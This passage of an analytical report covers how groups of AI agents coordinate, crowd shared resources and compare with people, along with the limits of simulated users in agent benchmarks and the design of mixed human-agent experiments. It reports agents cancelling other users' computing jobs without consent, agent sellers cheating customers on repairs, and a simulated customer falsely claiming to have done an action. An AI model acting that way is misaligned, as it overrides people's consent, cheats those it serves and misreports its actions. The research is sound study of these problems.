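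Reasoning doesn't always help, though. GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, got stuck on one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning, and averaged 92 minutes with the tip alone. Its stated reasons referred to other drivers in 88% of the decisions checked. A model that considers other drivers unprompted may make this mistake without a warning.

The researchers filled the mixed groups that needed the most people first, so those with 15 agents tended to get the people who arrived last. They also completed some groups after seeing earlier results, and the statistical test treats sets of groups as independent even though some shared recruitment sessions. Late arrivals might play differently, but this is unlikely to explain the main result, because every group with 15 agents was more unbalanced than every group with fewer, and once the agents crowd onto one road, their number alone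 accounts for most of that imbalance.

Real drivers have more than two roads to choose from and can change route partway, so the experiment is better evidence about how agents respond to shared messages than about commute times.

### Would different models help?

If the trouble comes from copies of the same model responding alike, mixing models might fix it. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simple tasks, such as naming a city or a colour, in which players won if their answer differed from their partner's. Two copies of the same model gave the same answer 27% of the time on average, compared with 8% for two different models and 4% for two people.

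The models often said correctly that the best strategy was to pick something obscure, but copies of the same model still chose the same obscure answer fairly often. Telling a model that it was playing against its own copy lowered the agreement rate by only two percentage points. Making the models' output more random helped, though they still matched more often than people did. Giving them the ages, jobs and backgrounds of real people made their answers somewhat more varied, but didn't help when the two players were already different models. Results varied widely among the 16 models tested in November 2025. Two copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 11% of the time, while two copies of Gemma3-27B agreed 93% of the time.

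Ballestero and colleagues use a model of hiring to illustrate the harm. Two firms each use an agent to screen the same applicants, half of whom are highly productive. An agent can study CVs or cover letters, which are equally informative. If the agents study different documents, 73% of the people hired are highly productive, but if both study the same one, only 69% are. When both agents read CVs, an applicant whose CV is bad by chance also loses the chance of a job at either firm.

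Drivers won't necessarily spread out across the roads just because they use agents from three different companies. Under the warning, GPT-5.4-mini took the less crowded road 4% of the time, and Claude and Gemini each took it 13% of the time. If drivers were split evenly among the three models and each model kept choosing that road at the same rate, about 10% of drivers would take it, and the average journey would be at least 86 minutes. Ezaki and colleagues haven't tested such a mixture, and the models might adapt to one another.

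*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) cites older research showing that simple programs can keep attendance at a bar close to its capacity if their strategies are diverse and uncorrelated. The language-model agents tested in the paper coordinated no better than people or simple programs.

### When everyone has the best agent

Buying a better agent may also stop being worthwhile once others buy it too. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, had 11 agents repeatedly choose between two sides. Each time, agents on the less popular side gained a point and the others lost one. Some agents used Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest a weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

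A single agent with the stronger model did 0.11 points better per round than the others. The advantage disappeared with two or three such agents, and six did 0.33 points worse than the weaker agents. Six of the 11 agents are a majority, and the majority loses by definition, so the six lose whenever they all act alike.

A short calculation shows when the advantage should disappear. Suppose each weaker agent picks a predictable side with probability ½ + *ε*, and each stronger agent spots this and picks the other side with probability *q*. The stronger agents make their own side the crowded one when their share of the group exceeds

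2*ε*/(2*ε* + 2*q* − 1).

Weaker agents that are hard to predict (a small *ε*) leave little to exploit, so a few stronger agents use it up. A more reliable model (a larger *q*) also reaches the limit at a smaller share of the group, because its copies act more alike. Chong and colleagues estimated *ε* at 0.039 and *q* at 0.737, which gives a limit of 14%. The measured advantage vanished at about 13%.

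That close match is partly luck. Each setting had at most three runs, and the data are consistent with a predicted limit anywhere from 7% to 25%. The small advantage of a single strong agent could also be due to chance. The loss with six agents is more believable, though it comes from only two runs.

### Giving agents different information

Another option is to keep the same model but give its copies different information. In the two-road game, warning only some of the agents worked better than warning all or none. In groups of 20, the average journey was 71 minutes when everyone got plain travel times, 65 when five agents got the tip and warning instead, and 95 when all 20 did. About 70% of agents with plain travel times took the less crowded road, and almost none of the warned agents did, so a mix of roughly seven unwarned agents to three warned ones puts close to half the group on that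 road.

A city would struggle to run its roads this way. It would have to know how each model responds to each message, and update the mixture whenever a company released a new model. It would also have to explain to some drivers why their advice differed from their neighbours'.

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), nine agents each had one job left and one chance to send it to a server. Server A could process six jobs and server B two. A had been down, and a shared record correctly showed that it was working again. Four of the five models tested sent almost every job to A, so three jobs failed while B went unused. The fifth, a Gemini model, sent too many jobs to B.

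The researchers then added a number between 0 and 1 to each agent's prompt, without saying what it was for. The table shows how many jobs each group completed on average, out of eight.

| Model | No number | Same number for the whole group | Different number for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
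| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Across all the groups, the agents in the last two columns saw the same set of prompts. Only the grouping differed, so the gain for Sol and Gemini must come from differences within a group. In a related test, Sol always chose A when its number was below 0.7 and usually chose B when it was higher, though nobody had suggested this rule. So when a whole group shared a high number, most of its jobs went to the small server.

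The trick doesn't work on every model. Haiku ignored the number, and in a separate test Claude Opus 5.5 refused a third of the requests that contained one. Chong and colleagues also gave their agents private random numbers. This made the stronger agents act less alike in two of three settings but didn't restore their advantage.

Haiku did spread out when the instructions said exactly which numbers meant B and which meant A. Groups then completed 7.46 jobs on average, short of eight because chance sometimes sent too many jobs to one server. Haiku still sent every job to A when told how many others were competing.

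To fill both servers reliably, somebody has to assign the jobs.

### One agent each or one for everyone

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared groups in which each user had their own agent with groups in which a single coordinator agent served everyone. They simulated settings where users share something scarce: a computing budget, a queue for releasing software, a clinic's calendar, and a group food order or holiday booking. The agents with separate users could message each other.

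The coordinator usually did better than separate agents. Using Claude Opus 5, it achieved 64% of the best possible result on the computing budget, compared with 30% for separate agents, and 92% compared with 81% in the software queue. At the clinic, urgent patients had to get an appointment in time, and any patient they displaced had to be rebooked. The coordinator managed this in 84% of cases and separate agents in 71%. In the group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as separate agents did.

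With the computing budget, another problem was that many agents did nothing. In groups of four using Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents took some action, but in groups of 16 only 10% did. No agent was responsible for deciding whose work mattered most, and the groups did better after the researchers added one with that job.

The problem with the group orders was timing. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the special request, but in a third to a half of cases it checked out before the message reached its context. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed orders, compared with 46% when the researchers simply reran them. Putting one agent in charge of checkout made little difference.

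More messages did not always help either. At the clinic, Opus 5's agents succeeded 81% of the time when they could share only patient notes and the calendar, but about 70% when they could also message each other.

A good group score can hide unfair treatment here too. Agents using GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, and runs with such interference usually scored higher for the group.

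A single coordinator may not always be best. With better instructions, including a rule against putting off urgent patients, the separate clinic agents succeeded 95% of the time and beat the coordinator, which hadn't received those instructions. A coordinator also needs everyone's trust. Patients might accept one that works for the clinic, but a buyer and a seller probably wouldn't let the same agent bargain for both. The study included no people, so it didn't test whether human users would notice that a group of agents had stalled and step in.

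### Agents that improve the group

A few machines can also make a human group work better. Ezaki and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Shirado and Christakis in which programs that acted partly at random improved coordination among people in a network. This result fits the later finding that a group can benefit when some members act differently from the rest. Ezaki and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Crandall and colleagues, in which machines cooperated with people about as well as people cooperate with each other. Both studies predate modern language models.

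Agents might also change what people consider a fair deal. Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026) studied this mathematically in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*. In their model, a proposer offers a receiver either 50% or 10% of a sum of money. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. Each role has 100 people, who gradually copy whoever earns more. The researchers then add agents that never change their behaviour.

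Agents that refused low offers made the population fairer than agents that made generous offers did. If half of all receivers refuse an offer of 10%, a proposer who makes it earns 45% of the money on average, less than the 50% from a fair offer, so proposers learn to make fair offers. A generous agent gives human receivers no reason to refuse low offers, because they get the same fair offer from it whether or not they would have accepted less, and being willing to accept less earns them extra from everyone else.

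The number of agents needed depends on how consistently people copy higher earners. When people copy almost at random, one strict agent is enough. When they nearly always copy higher earners, it takes about 58 strict agents alongside the 100 human receivers, and generous agents alone fail. A third type, which offers 50% only to receivers who would refuse anything lower, needs fewer agents than either. It makes refusing low offers profitable, but it also pays the least to people who accept them.

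The model contains no human data, and its most doubtful assumption is that people copy an agent as readily as another person. Someone who watches an agent turn down money may conclude only that the agent is badly designed. A freelancer whose strict agent refuses a low offer also loses that job, and most of the benefit goes to other freelancers who get better offers later. Few people would choose such an agent for themselves, so a union or a platform might have to provide it.

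## Can simulated people stand in for real ones in tests?

Like Magentic Marketplace, many tests of agents that serve customers involve no people. They use a simulated user, which is a language model prompted to play a person.

Simulated users are cheaper and much faster than people. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) spent between 0.6 and 18 cents per conversation on the model that played the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) expected people to need 35 to 40 minutes for four such conversations, or about $2.35 per conversation at $15 an hour. Developers also use simulated users to train agents. At that pace, a training run that attempts 1,000 tasks 64 times each would take people about 10,000 hours.

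A developer can also test two agents on the same simulated customer with the same problem, or rerun a failed conversation after fixing the agent. Mistakes such as cancelling the wrong flight don't affect real customers.

### A customer with a broken phone

Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, launched the best-known test of this kind, τ-bench, in June 2024. The current version, τ³-Bench, came out in March 2026 and covers airlines, shops, telecoms and banking.

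*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduced telecom tasks in which the customer has to act as well as talk. Before the conversation starts, software creates a fault, for instance by putting a simulated phone into airplane mode. The model playing the customer reads a private description of the problem, and sometimes of a personality to adopt, such as that of someone who knows little about technology. It then writes that its mobile data isn't working.

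The agent sees this message, the company's policy and the customer's records. It can turn on roaming for the account, but it can't touch the phone, so it has to ask the customer to check the settings. The model playing the customer has 30 functions for this, such as reading the status bar or switching off airplane mode, and should use them only when the agent asks. The agent passes if a software check at the end shows that the phone works.

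Guiding the customer is a large part of the difficulty. When Barres and colleagues let models from 2025 operate the phone themselves, their success rates rose by about 20 percentage points.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added the banking tasks, in which the agent must find the right policy among about 700 documents. Rules control what the simulated customer does at important moments. For example, once the agent has frozen all three of a customer's debit cards, the customer mentions that one of them was in a jacket pocket. Software then compares the bank's database with the correct final version. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), this grading involves no AI judgment in 96 of the 97 tasks. When the benchmark launched, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks. Jain and Sandhu later measured 41% to 46% for GPT-5.5, depending on which model played the customer.

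An agent can't pass a database check just by sounding convincing, but the check doesn't measure how the customer felt, how often they had to repeat themselves or whether they would come back. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had people play the customers in the airline and shop tasks. Those people considered 70.6% of the officially failed conversations successful, and rated a third of the officially successful ones as failures or only partial successes. Customers' ratings aren't always more accurate than the check, since someone may be delighted with a refund that the shop's policy forbids. But some of the official answers are wrong too. Sierra corrected many tasks in the March release, yet *J-tau* (2026) reports that some still have no solution or no single correct outcome.

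### Putting people in the customer's place

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people online to play the customer in 165 tasks that normally use simulated customers. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. With simulated customers, its success rate reached 77.8% for the highest-scoring of 31 simulators, and most of the general-purpose models also produced higher rates than people did. With about 495 human conversations, chance would rarely move the 63.6% figure by more than 4 points.

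Seshadri and colleagues ran a similar experiment with an older agent, GPT-4o, and found that averages can hide much of the error. They chose 18 shop tasks so that the agent's success rate with simulated customers was spread evenly from 0% to 100%, which makes the simulated average 50%. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. That looks close, but the simulation was too pessimistic about some tasks and too optimistic about others. To stop such errors from cancelling out, the researchers calculated

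Σ *wᵢ* |*hᵢ* − *sᵢ*|,

where *hᵢ* and *sᵢ* are the success rates with people and with simulated customers at difficulty level *i*, and *wᵢ* is the share of human conversations at that level. The average gap was 15.1 percentage points.

On the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. Luck in choosing the tasks probably explains part of this gap. The researchers had run each task only five times, and an agent with a true success rate of 30% on a task will fail five times in a row about 17% of the time. Luck is a weaker explanation for the tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, where the agent succeeded with only 39% of people. But there were only three tasks at each level.

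The causes of failure also differed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. In the simulated conversations, they blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of failures and the customer alone for 40%. In those with people, the figures were 24.5% and 62.2%. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would spend too much time on the agent's own mistakes and too little on helping it cope with confused customers.

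Results can also depend on which model simulates the customer. Jain and Sandhu kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks and tried seven models as the customer. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% across all tasks, and from 58.8% to 88.6% on the shop tasks. A company could therefore make its agent look much better by choosing a different model to simulate the customer.

*AppWorld-UL* (2026) is more encouraging. It reports that researchers judged only four of 312 replies from a simulated user to be wrong, and that changing the model that played the user made little difference to the agent's score. But judging replies one at a time can't show whether the simulated users all sound alike.

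### Why simulated customers are easier to serve

Simulated customers tend to be more polite and thorough than real ones. In Zhou and colleagues' data, 49% of the messages GPT-4o wrote as a customer contained a polite expression, compared with 15.3% of people's messages. People kept 29% of their messages to three words or fewer, while GPT-4o did so in 1% of its messages. In one task, a person returning an air purifier took eight messages and gave details only when the agent asked, while GPT-4o wrote full sentences and finished in three.

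Many simulated customers also volunteer information too early, even though their instructions tell them to wait. In Jain and Sandhu's tests, the customer broke its instructions in some way in 24.4% of the successful conversations, most often by disclosing information early. Early disclosure hardly affected the success rate, but it left the agent with less to find out. Another customer said it was turning off airplane mode but didn't, and the agent still passed.

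Telling the model to be more difficult doesn't necessarily make it more like a real person. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal things gradually, show uncertainty and get annoyed at mistakes. It became less polite, but it expressed uncertainty in 13% of messages, compared with 7% before and 6% for people. Its score on an overall index of resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. *CRAB-Bench* (2026) reports that a more human-like simulated user cut agents' success rates by 19% to 57%, but lower success rates don't by themselves show that a simulation is more realistic. Four models trained specially to imitate people also produced lower success rates than real people did, apparently because they were bad at following the task.

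Simulated people also vary less than real ones when they are all copies of one model, as in the two-road game. This is a weakness because differences between real customers affect how well an agent serves them. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, GPT-4o succeeded with 50.6% of American participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among those aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the last figure comes from only 22 people. Tests with the simulated customer did not reveal this gap between dialects.

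Simulated customers also have nothing at stake. They don't panic about a missed flight, and they don't lie about a broken parcel to get a refund unless someone tells them to. The human participants had little at stake either, because they were playing customers with made-up problems. Some of the failures blamed on them may have come from forgetting part of a script, and real customers don't follow one. So the 63.6% is a better guide than the 77.8%, but it isn't the success rate with real customers.

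When the same model plays both the customer and the agent, the two may share blind spots. Suppose a customer wants to return something from "my last order", and the shop has one order that arrived yesterday and a newer one still on its way. A person and an agent might interpret the phrase differently. Two copies of one model are more likely to interpret it the same way, so the test may miss the misunderstanding. There is little direct evidence of how much this matters. Seshadri and colleagues found that GPT-4o's success rate varied least between runs when GPT-4o also played the customer, but they had only three runs with each model. Using several models from different companies as customers is a simple precaution, and it also shows how much the score depends on the choice of customer model.

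### The same game with people and with models

Games offer a cleaner comparison, because researchers can give people and models the same starting position. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people play a chip-swapping game like the one in *Choose Your Agent*, but without AI help. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone. Each player had a private value, between 10 cents and $1, for each of the other colours. Players earned whatever they gained by trading. The researchers then replayed the games with groups of language models, and with groups of programs that estimated the other players' values from the offers those players accepted and refused.

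In the three-colour version, people achieved 59% of the largest possible gain and GPT-4o achieved 62%. The specialised programs did best, with 74% to 80% across the versions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worst, with 42% to 45%.

People and GPT-4o reached similar totals in different ways. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for, and other people often refused. GPT-4o tended to offer more than it asked for, and other copies of it usually accepted. It sometimes proposed trades that would lose money, such as paying two green chips for a blue one worth 90 cents to it. A developer who practised on GPT-4o players would therefore expect people to accept offers that many would refuse. These models date from 2024, but GPT-5.4 was also generous when it bargained with people in Osaka.

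*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) compares agents with people in a market where sellers know more than their customers, as in car repair. Each customer has either a small or a serious problem, and only the seller can tell which. The seller may do the cheap repair when the problem is serious, or charge for work that wasn't needed or wasn't done. Four sellers and four customers, all GPT-5.1, traded for 16 rounds. The human results come from a laboratory experiment published in 2011.

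The table shows the markets in which customers couldn't recognise a seller from one round to the next. In half of these markets, a rule required the bill to match the repair.

| Outcome | People, no rule | People, with rule | Agents, no rule | Agents, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who bought a repair | 73% | 88% | 77% | 98.5% |
| Serious problems given the cheap repair | 73% | 53% | 99.8% | 100% |
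| Average price | 5.35 | 5.19 | 4.66 | 2.70 |
| Customers per active seller | 1.5 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Share of possible gains achieved | 13% | 34% | 47% | 9% |

Without the rule, agents bought repairs as often as people did, and cheating was common in both markets. But the agents paid less and mostly chose the same seller, usually the cheapest. The rule more than doubled the gains among people but eliminated most of them among agents. The agents seem to have looked only for low prices, without considering which repair those prices made more profitable for the seller. A regulator who tested the rule only on agents would have rejected it, even though it helps people.

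The comparison isn't exact, because human sellers earned a little even when they had no customers, whereas the agents earned nothing, and the researchers told the agents that the other players were AI. The agents' behaviour also depended heavily on the prompt. When prompted to maximise the combined earnings of both sides, agent sellers used the cheap repair for only about 6% of serious problems in the market without the rule. A researcher could probably mix honest and dishonest agents until they cheated as often as people do, but a new rule might still change the agents' cheating in the opposite direction from people's.

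### Larger simulated societies

This problem mostly disappears if the real market will contain only agents, because then the simulated agents aren't standing in for people. *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) presents a testbed for such markets. In the main experiment, 25 agents running on five models hired one another for tasks such as data analysis. The buyer had to pay at least half the agreed price and decided whether to pay the rest after seeing the work. Each task came from an existing benchmark, so the researchers could score the work and tell whether the payment was fair. Buyers underpaid for 14% of the adequate work.

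Diagon is suited to questions about rules. When agents could see which family of models a trading partner belonged to, they traded much more within their own family, and their work didn't improve. Replacing unsuccessful agents six times faster made the work worse. A platform could learn both before opening. But Diagon can't predict how a human freelancer would react to losing half her fee. Other models or tasks might also give different results.

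Concordia, an open-source library from Google DeepMind, suits more open-ended questions, such as how a neighbourhood group might react when a member sends an agent to its meetings. Researchers describe the characters and setting in ordinary language, so they can easily explore situations that nobody has programmed in detail. The characters say what they want to do, and another language model, called the game master after the referee in tabletop role-playing games, decides what happens. However, where no fixed rules apply, the consequences are also a language model's guess. Researchers should therefore treat a result, such as the neighbours forgiving a rude agent, as a hypothesis to test on real people.

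### Checking a simulation against a few people

A simulation can show that an agent can make a serious mistake. If an agent overspends or sends a confidential file to the wrong person while serving a patient simulated customer who explains everything, it could do the same with a real one. Someone should read the conversation before drawing that conclusion, in case the simulated customer caused the failure. Simulations can also reveal problems that arise only from agents interacting with each other, such as crowding onto the same road.

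Tests with simulated people can only suggest how often an agent will fail with real people, whether those people will lose patience with it or take advantage of it, and whether a new rule will help them. Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because real people can keep trying new approaches, as journalists did with Anthropic's shop agent.

To estimate a success rate, Zhou and colleagues recommend running all the tasks with simulated users and a smaller set with people, including easy and hard tasks from every area. If people do a random sample of the tasks, a simple correction is

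*S* + (*h* − *s*),

where *S* is the simulated success rate on all tasks, and *h* and *s* are the rates with people and with simulated users on the tasks that both did. Suppose an agent succeeds on 78% of 1,000 tasks in simulation. On 100 of them, it succeeds 77 times with simulated users and 64 times with people. The corrected estimate is 78 − 13 = 65%.

How much the simulation helps depends on how often the simulated and human results agree on the same task. If they differ on 15 of the 100 tasks, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. If they differ on 35, it is about 11 points, which is larger than the 9 points from using the 100 human results alone. The developer should then ignore the simulated success rate and use the simulation only to look for mistakes.

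A hundred conversations are enough to show a gap as large as the one Zhou and colleagues found, but not to rank similar agents. A developer would need about 1,400 human conversations with each agent to have an 80% chance of telling apart one that succeeds with 64% of people and one that succeeds with 69%. The sample also has to resemble the people the agent will serve. If only five of the hundred participants are older speakers of African American Vernacular English, the average will barely change even if the agent fails all five. The developer should therefore recruit more people from any group the agent might serve badly and report their results separately.

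## How can people and agents be tested together?

Testing an agent with one customer at a time, even a real one, can't show how it affects everyone else on the same channel. A plumber may lose work to faster rivals without ever exchanging a message with their agents. To measure her loss, researchers need people and agents in the same market at the same time, and such tests are still rare for agents that can read and write. In Magentic Marketplace, Bansal and colleagues tested only agents and left mixed markets to future work.

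Software is less of an obstacle to these experiments than it used to be. *Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) describes a free platform for live groups of people and language models. In one year, 88 experimenters created 597 experiments on it. *Pairit* (Ju and Aral, 2026) describes another, which stores an experiment's whole set-up in one file that other researchers can inspect and run again.

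### What to vary and what to measure

An experiment can separate causes only if it changes one feature of the channel at a time. The failures described so far suggest five features to test.

| Feature | Possible settings | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Agent share | 0%, 20%, 50% or 80% of sellers use an agent | The number of sellers and jobs |
| Reply speed | Instant, or as slow as people | How the agent writes its replies |
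| Disclosure | A label on every agent, or a general notice that some sellers may be agents | The agents and their reply times |
| Model quality | A cheap model or a leading one | The principals' instructions |
| Written rules | A posted rule, or the same rule left for newcomers to work out | How members apply the rule |

The share of participants who have agents needs special care in these tests, because an agent can help its user at other participants' expense. Suppose ten sellers compete for 100 jobs, and the five with agents get 12 jobs each while the other five get 8 each. Comparing the two groups makes an agent seem to be worth four jobs, even though the total number of jobs hasn't changed.

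A randomized saturation design can reveal this. *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022) describes how researchers first randomly assign each group the share of its members who will be treated, then randomly choose those members. Two of the ten sellers might get an agent in some rooms, and eight of the ten in others. The useful comparison is between sellers without agents in the two sets of rooms. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu and Shaikh, 2026) provides statistical tests for this comparison, including a test of the claim that nobody without the treatment does worse as the treated share rises.

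Measuring only the earnings of people and agents misses anyone who gives up. If three of ten sellers leave after earning $2 each and the other seven earn $10 each, the average is $10 among those who stayed but $7.60 among all ten. Deliberate Lab lets experimenters remove and replace unresponsive participants, because one dropout can spoil a whole group's data. But in a test of agents, dropouts may be part of the harm, so the results should include them.

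Complaints are worth counting, although people complain only when they know something went wrong and whom to blame. Researchers could measure trust better with money than with a questionnaire, by inviting all the participants back for another session and asking how much extra pay they would want if agents were taking part again.

Experiments have to include bystanders, or nobody will record what they lose. A few participants could use the same message board for something unrelated, such as finding a lost parcel, while researchers measure how long they spend sorting through agents' offers. Researchers should report results separately for people, agents' principals and bystanders, because an average can hide who loses, as the two-road game showed.

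### Does an instant reply harm human sellers?

An experiment can recreate the plumber's problem. Each room is an online market for imaginary household repairs, with ten people selling, ten agents selling and ten people buying. Every seller has a private cost for each job, and every buyer has a private value. If a repair is worth $5 to the buyer and costs the seller $2, a price of $3 earns the buyer $2 and the seller $1. People keep the money they earn, while agents earn money for principals outside the room, who lose money if an agent is cheated.

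In half of the rooms, chosen at random, the agents reply instantly. In the rest, each agent writes its reply just as quickly, but the platform delays it to match reply times from an earlier session with human sellers. The agents get no extra time to think, so the replies differ only in when they arrive.

The platform's rules must not favour either people or agents. In the mixed prediction markets in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026), the server processed all the agents' trades before any person's. With a queue like that, human sellers could lose work to agents no matter how long the agents waited.

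Half of the rooms at each speed label the agents, and the other half only have a notice at the start that some sellers may be agents. A detailed quote that arrives after two seconds is unlikely to come from a person, so without the labelled rooms, the researchers couldn't tell whether buyers were reacting to the speed itself or to discovering that the seller was an AI.

*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) used a similar arrangement in a market for small computer games designed by either an AI or a person working with one. Telling buyers who had designed a game made no clear difference to what they would pay. That result is believable because buyers who saw the information remembered it correctly for 92.8% of the games, and buyers who didn't see it couldn't tell the two kinds of game apart. The repair market needs the same checks, and buyers there will probably be better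 at telling agents from people when the agents act instantly.

### Keeping the market realistic

Simplifying a market to make it easier to analyse can create effects that don't exist outside the laboratory. Cartlidge and Cliff (2018), in *Modelling complex financial markets using real-time human-agent trading experiments*, compared 12 markets in which orders arrived in a fixed cycle, most profitable first, with 11 in which the same orders arrived in random order. In the fixed-cycle markets, the fastest robots did clearly better than slower ones, and profits and early prices were further from their theoretical levels. None of these effects was statistically clear when orders arrived at random, so the researchers treat them as products of the experimental design.

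The repair market should therefore send out jobs at irregular times. Participants in an experiment may also answer in 15 seconds because they are watching the screen, while a working plumber is often busy with another job. Giving the human sellers another paid task, such as proofreading, would make their reply times more realistic. Otherwise the experiment would understate the advantage of an instant reply.

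How participants are paid also affects how realistic a test is. In one series of experiments, Cartlidge and Cliff paid each participant £20 for taking part, plus £40 to whoever made the most profit and £20 to the runner-up. Prizes like these give someone far behind a reason to gamble or stop trying. Paying participants for each deal is closer to real work such as plumbing, where people are paid by the job.

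That series also shows why researchers should test more than one speed and report people's results separately. The robots had a faulty rule that made them accept the other side's price too readily. People earned 96% of their theoretical profit when the robots paused for 10 seconds between actions, but 91% when the pause was a tenth of a second. The robots earned about 96% either way, partly because when the fault made one robot lose money, the gain often went to another robot. The series had only seven markets, but researchers who checked only the robots' profits, or tested only slow robots, would have missed the drop in people's profits.

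### How many rooms it takes

The sample size depends on the smallest effect worth finding. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the usual formula for comparing two averages. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)²/*d*² people.

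For a medium effect, *d* = 0.5, this gives 63, and a slightly more exact method gives 64. But the formula assumes that each person's result is independent of everyone else's. Ten sellers in one room share the same buyers, agents and any price war, so their earnings will tend to rise and fall together. They therefore provide less information than ten sellers from different rooms. The agents' speed is also the same for everyone in a room, so the researchers assign speeds at random to whole rooms.

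If *m* is the number of human sellers per room and *ρ* is the correlation between their earnings, the sample has to grow by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

With ten sellers and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. This raises the number of human sellers at each speed from 64 to about 179, which takes 18 rooms. The whole experiment needs 36 rooms, nine for each combination of speed and labelling, with 360 human sellers and 360 buyers. At $20 a person, it would cost about $14,400.

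A correlation of 0.2 is a cautious guess, since *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most such correlations between 0 and 0.2. Those figures come from settings such as classrooms, where students don't compete for the same customers, so a pilot should measure the correlation directly.

Bigger rooms would help little. Doubling the human sellers to 20 per room would reduce the rooms needed at each speed only from 18 to 16, while nearly doubling the total number of sellers. However large the rooms were, the experiment would still need 13 at each speed. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* (Hemming and Taljaard, 2023) therefore advises adding groups rather than enlarging them. It also suggests 25% more groups when group sizes may vary, as they will if people drop out, and a statistical correction when there are fewer than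 about 40 groups. Adding 25% would bring the experiment to 23 rooms at each speed and give it some protection against uneven dropout.

Running every room at both speeds would cost even less. But sellers who learned in the first half that replying was pointless might not bother replying in the second half, even after the agents slowed down.

### The result that would refute the hypothesis

The hypothesis is that human sellers earn less when agents reply instantly than when the same agents reply at a human pace. The researchers should state in advance the smallest loss that would matter, and treat the hypothesis as refuted if the results rule out a loss that large. Failing to find a statistically significant loss would not be enough, because a small or noisy experiment can easily miss one.

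Suppose sellers' earnings have a standard deviation of $6, so a medium effect is $3. With 18 rooms at each speed, the margin of error is about $2.10. If human sellers earned the same on average at both speeds, the experiment would rule out a $3 loss but not a $2 one. Ruling out a $1.20 loss would take about 54 rooms at each speed.

The 36 rooms are enough to measure the effect of speed, which is the main question, but too few to show whether labels change that effect. Detecting a $3 difference in the effect between labelled and unlabelled rooms would take four times as many. The experiment also can't show whether human sellers would be better off with no agents at all. Testing that would require some rooms where all 20 sellers are people.

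A clear loss could occur because buyers choose the first quote they see, or because human sellers get discouraged and stop quoting. Researchers could tell these apart by checking the logs for how many human quotes each buyer had received before choosing. Making buyers wait might help if they often choose before any human quote arrives, but it probably won't if they ignore human quotes they have already read.

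### A test for misread norms

A norm test needs rules that no model could have learned in training. Researchers could pay 20 people to run a small swap group for a few weeks and let them settle on house rules. Members might give whoever asks first a day to decide, and they might avoid asking why an item is being given away. By the end, the group's old conversations would show the rules in use even though nobody had written them down.

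Agents and human newcomers would then join with the same task, such as getting a child's bicycle. Some would see only the current offers. Others would also see past conversations, a written list of the rules, or that list with a reason for each rule. An agent that behaves well only when it has the list has trouble learning from examples. If an agent breaks a rule that it can repeat correctly when asked, more reminders of the rules won't help.

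The members would judge the messages without knowing who wrote them. If half the members see nothing wrong with a message, the supposed rule isn't really shared and the case shouldn't count as a breach. Agents should be compared with human newcomers, who also make mistakes. If 30% of newcomers and 35% of agents break a rule in their first message, the agents are hardly worse. Behaviour after a rebuke may matter more, because a person who apologises and stops causes less trouble than an agent that breaks the same rule again the next day.

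Researchers can easily have an agent join copies of the same group a thousand times, but this would show only how it behaves in that group. To learn how well it picks up norms in general, they need to test it in many groups with different rules.

Members of a group invented for a study also have little at stake. Established communities would be better judges, but they haven't volunteered for experiments. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) avoided this problem by analysing the reasons Wikipedia editors had already given in public for flagging text as AI-generated. The researchers made no edits and sent editors no messages, in keeping with Wikipedia's policy that research projects shouldn't treat it as a laboratory. This kind of evidence shows what members object to, but not whether a clearer rule would have prevented it.

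### A test for exploitation in both directions

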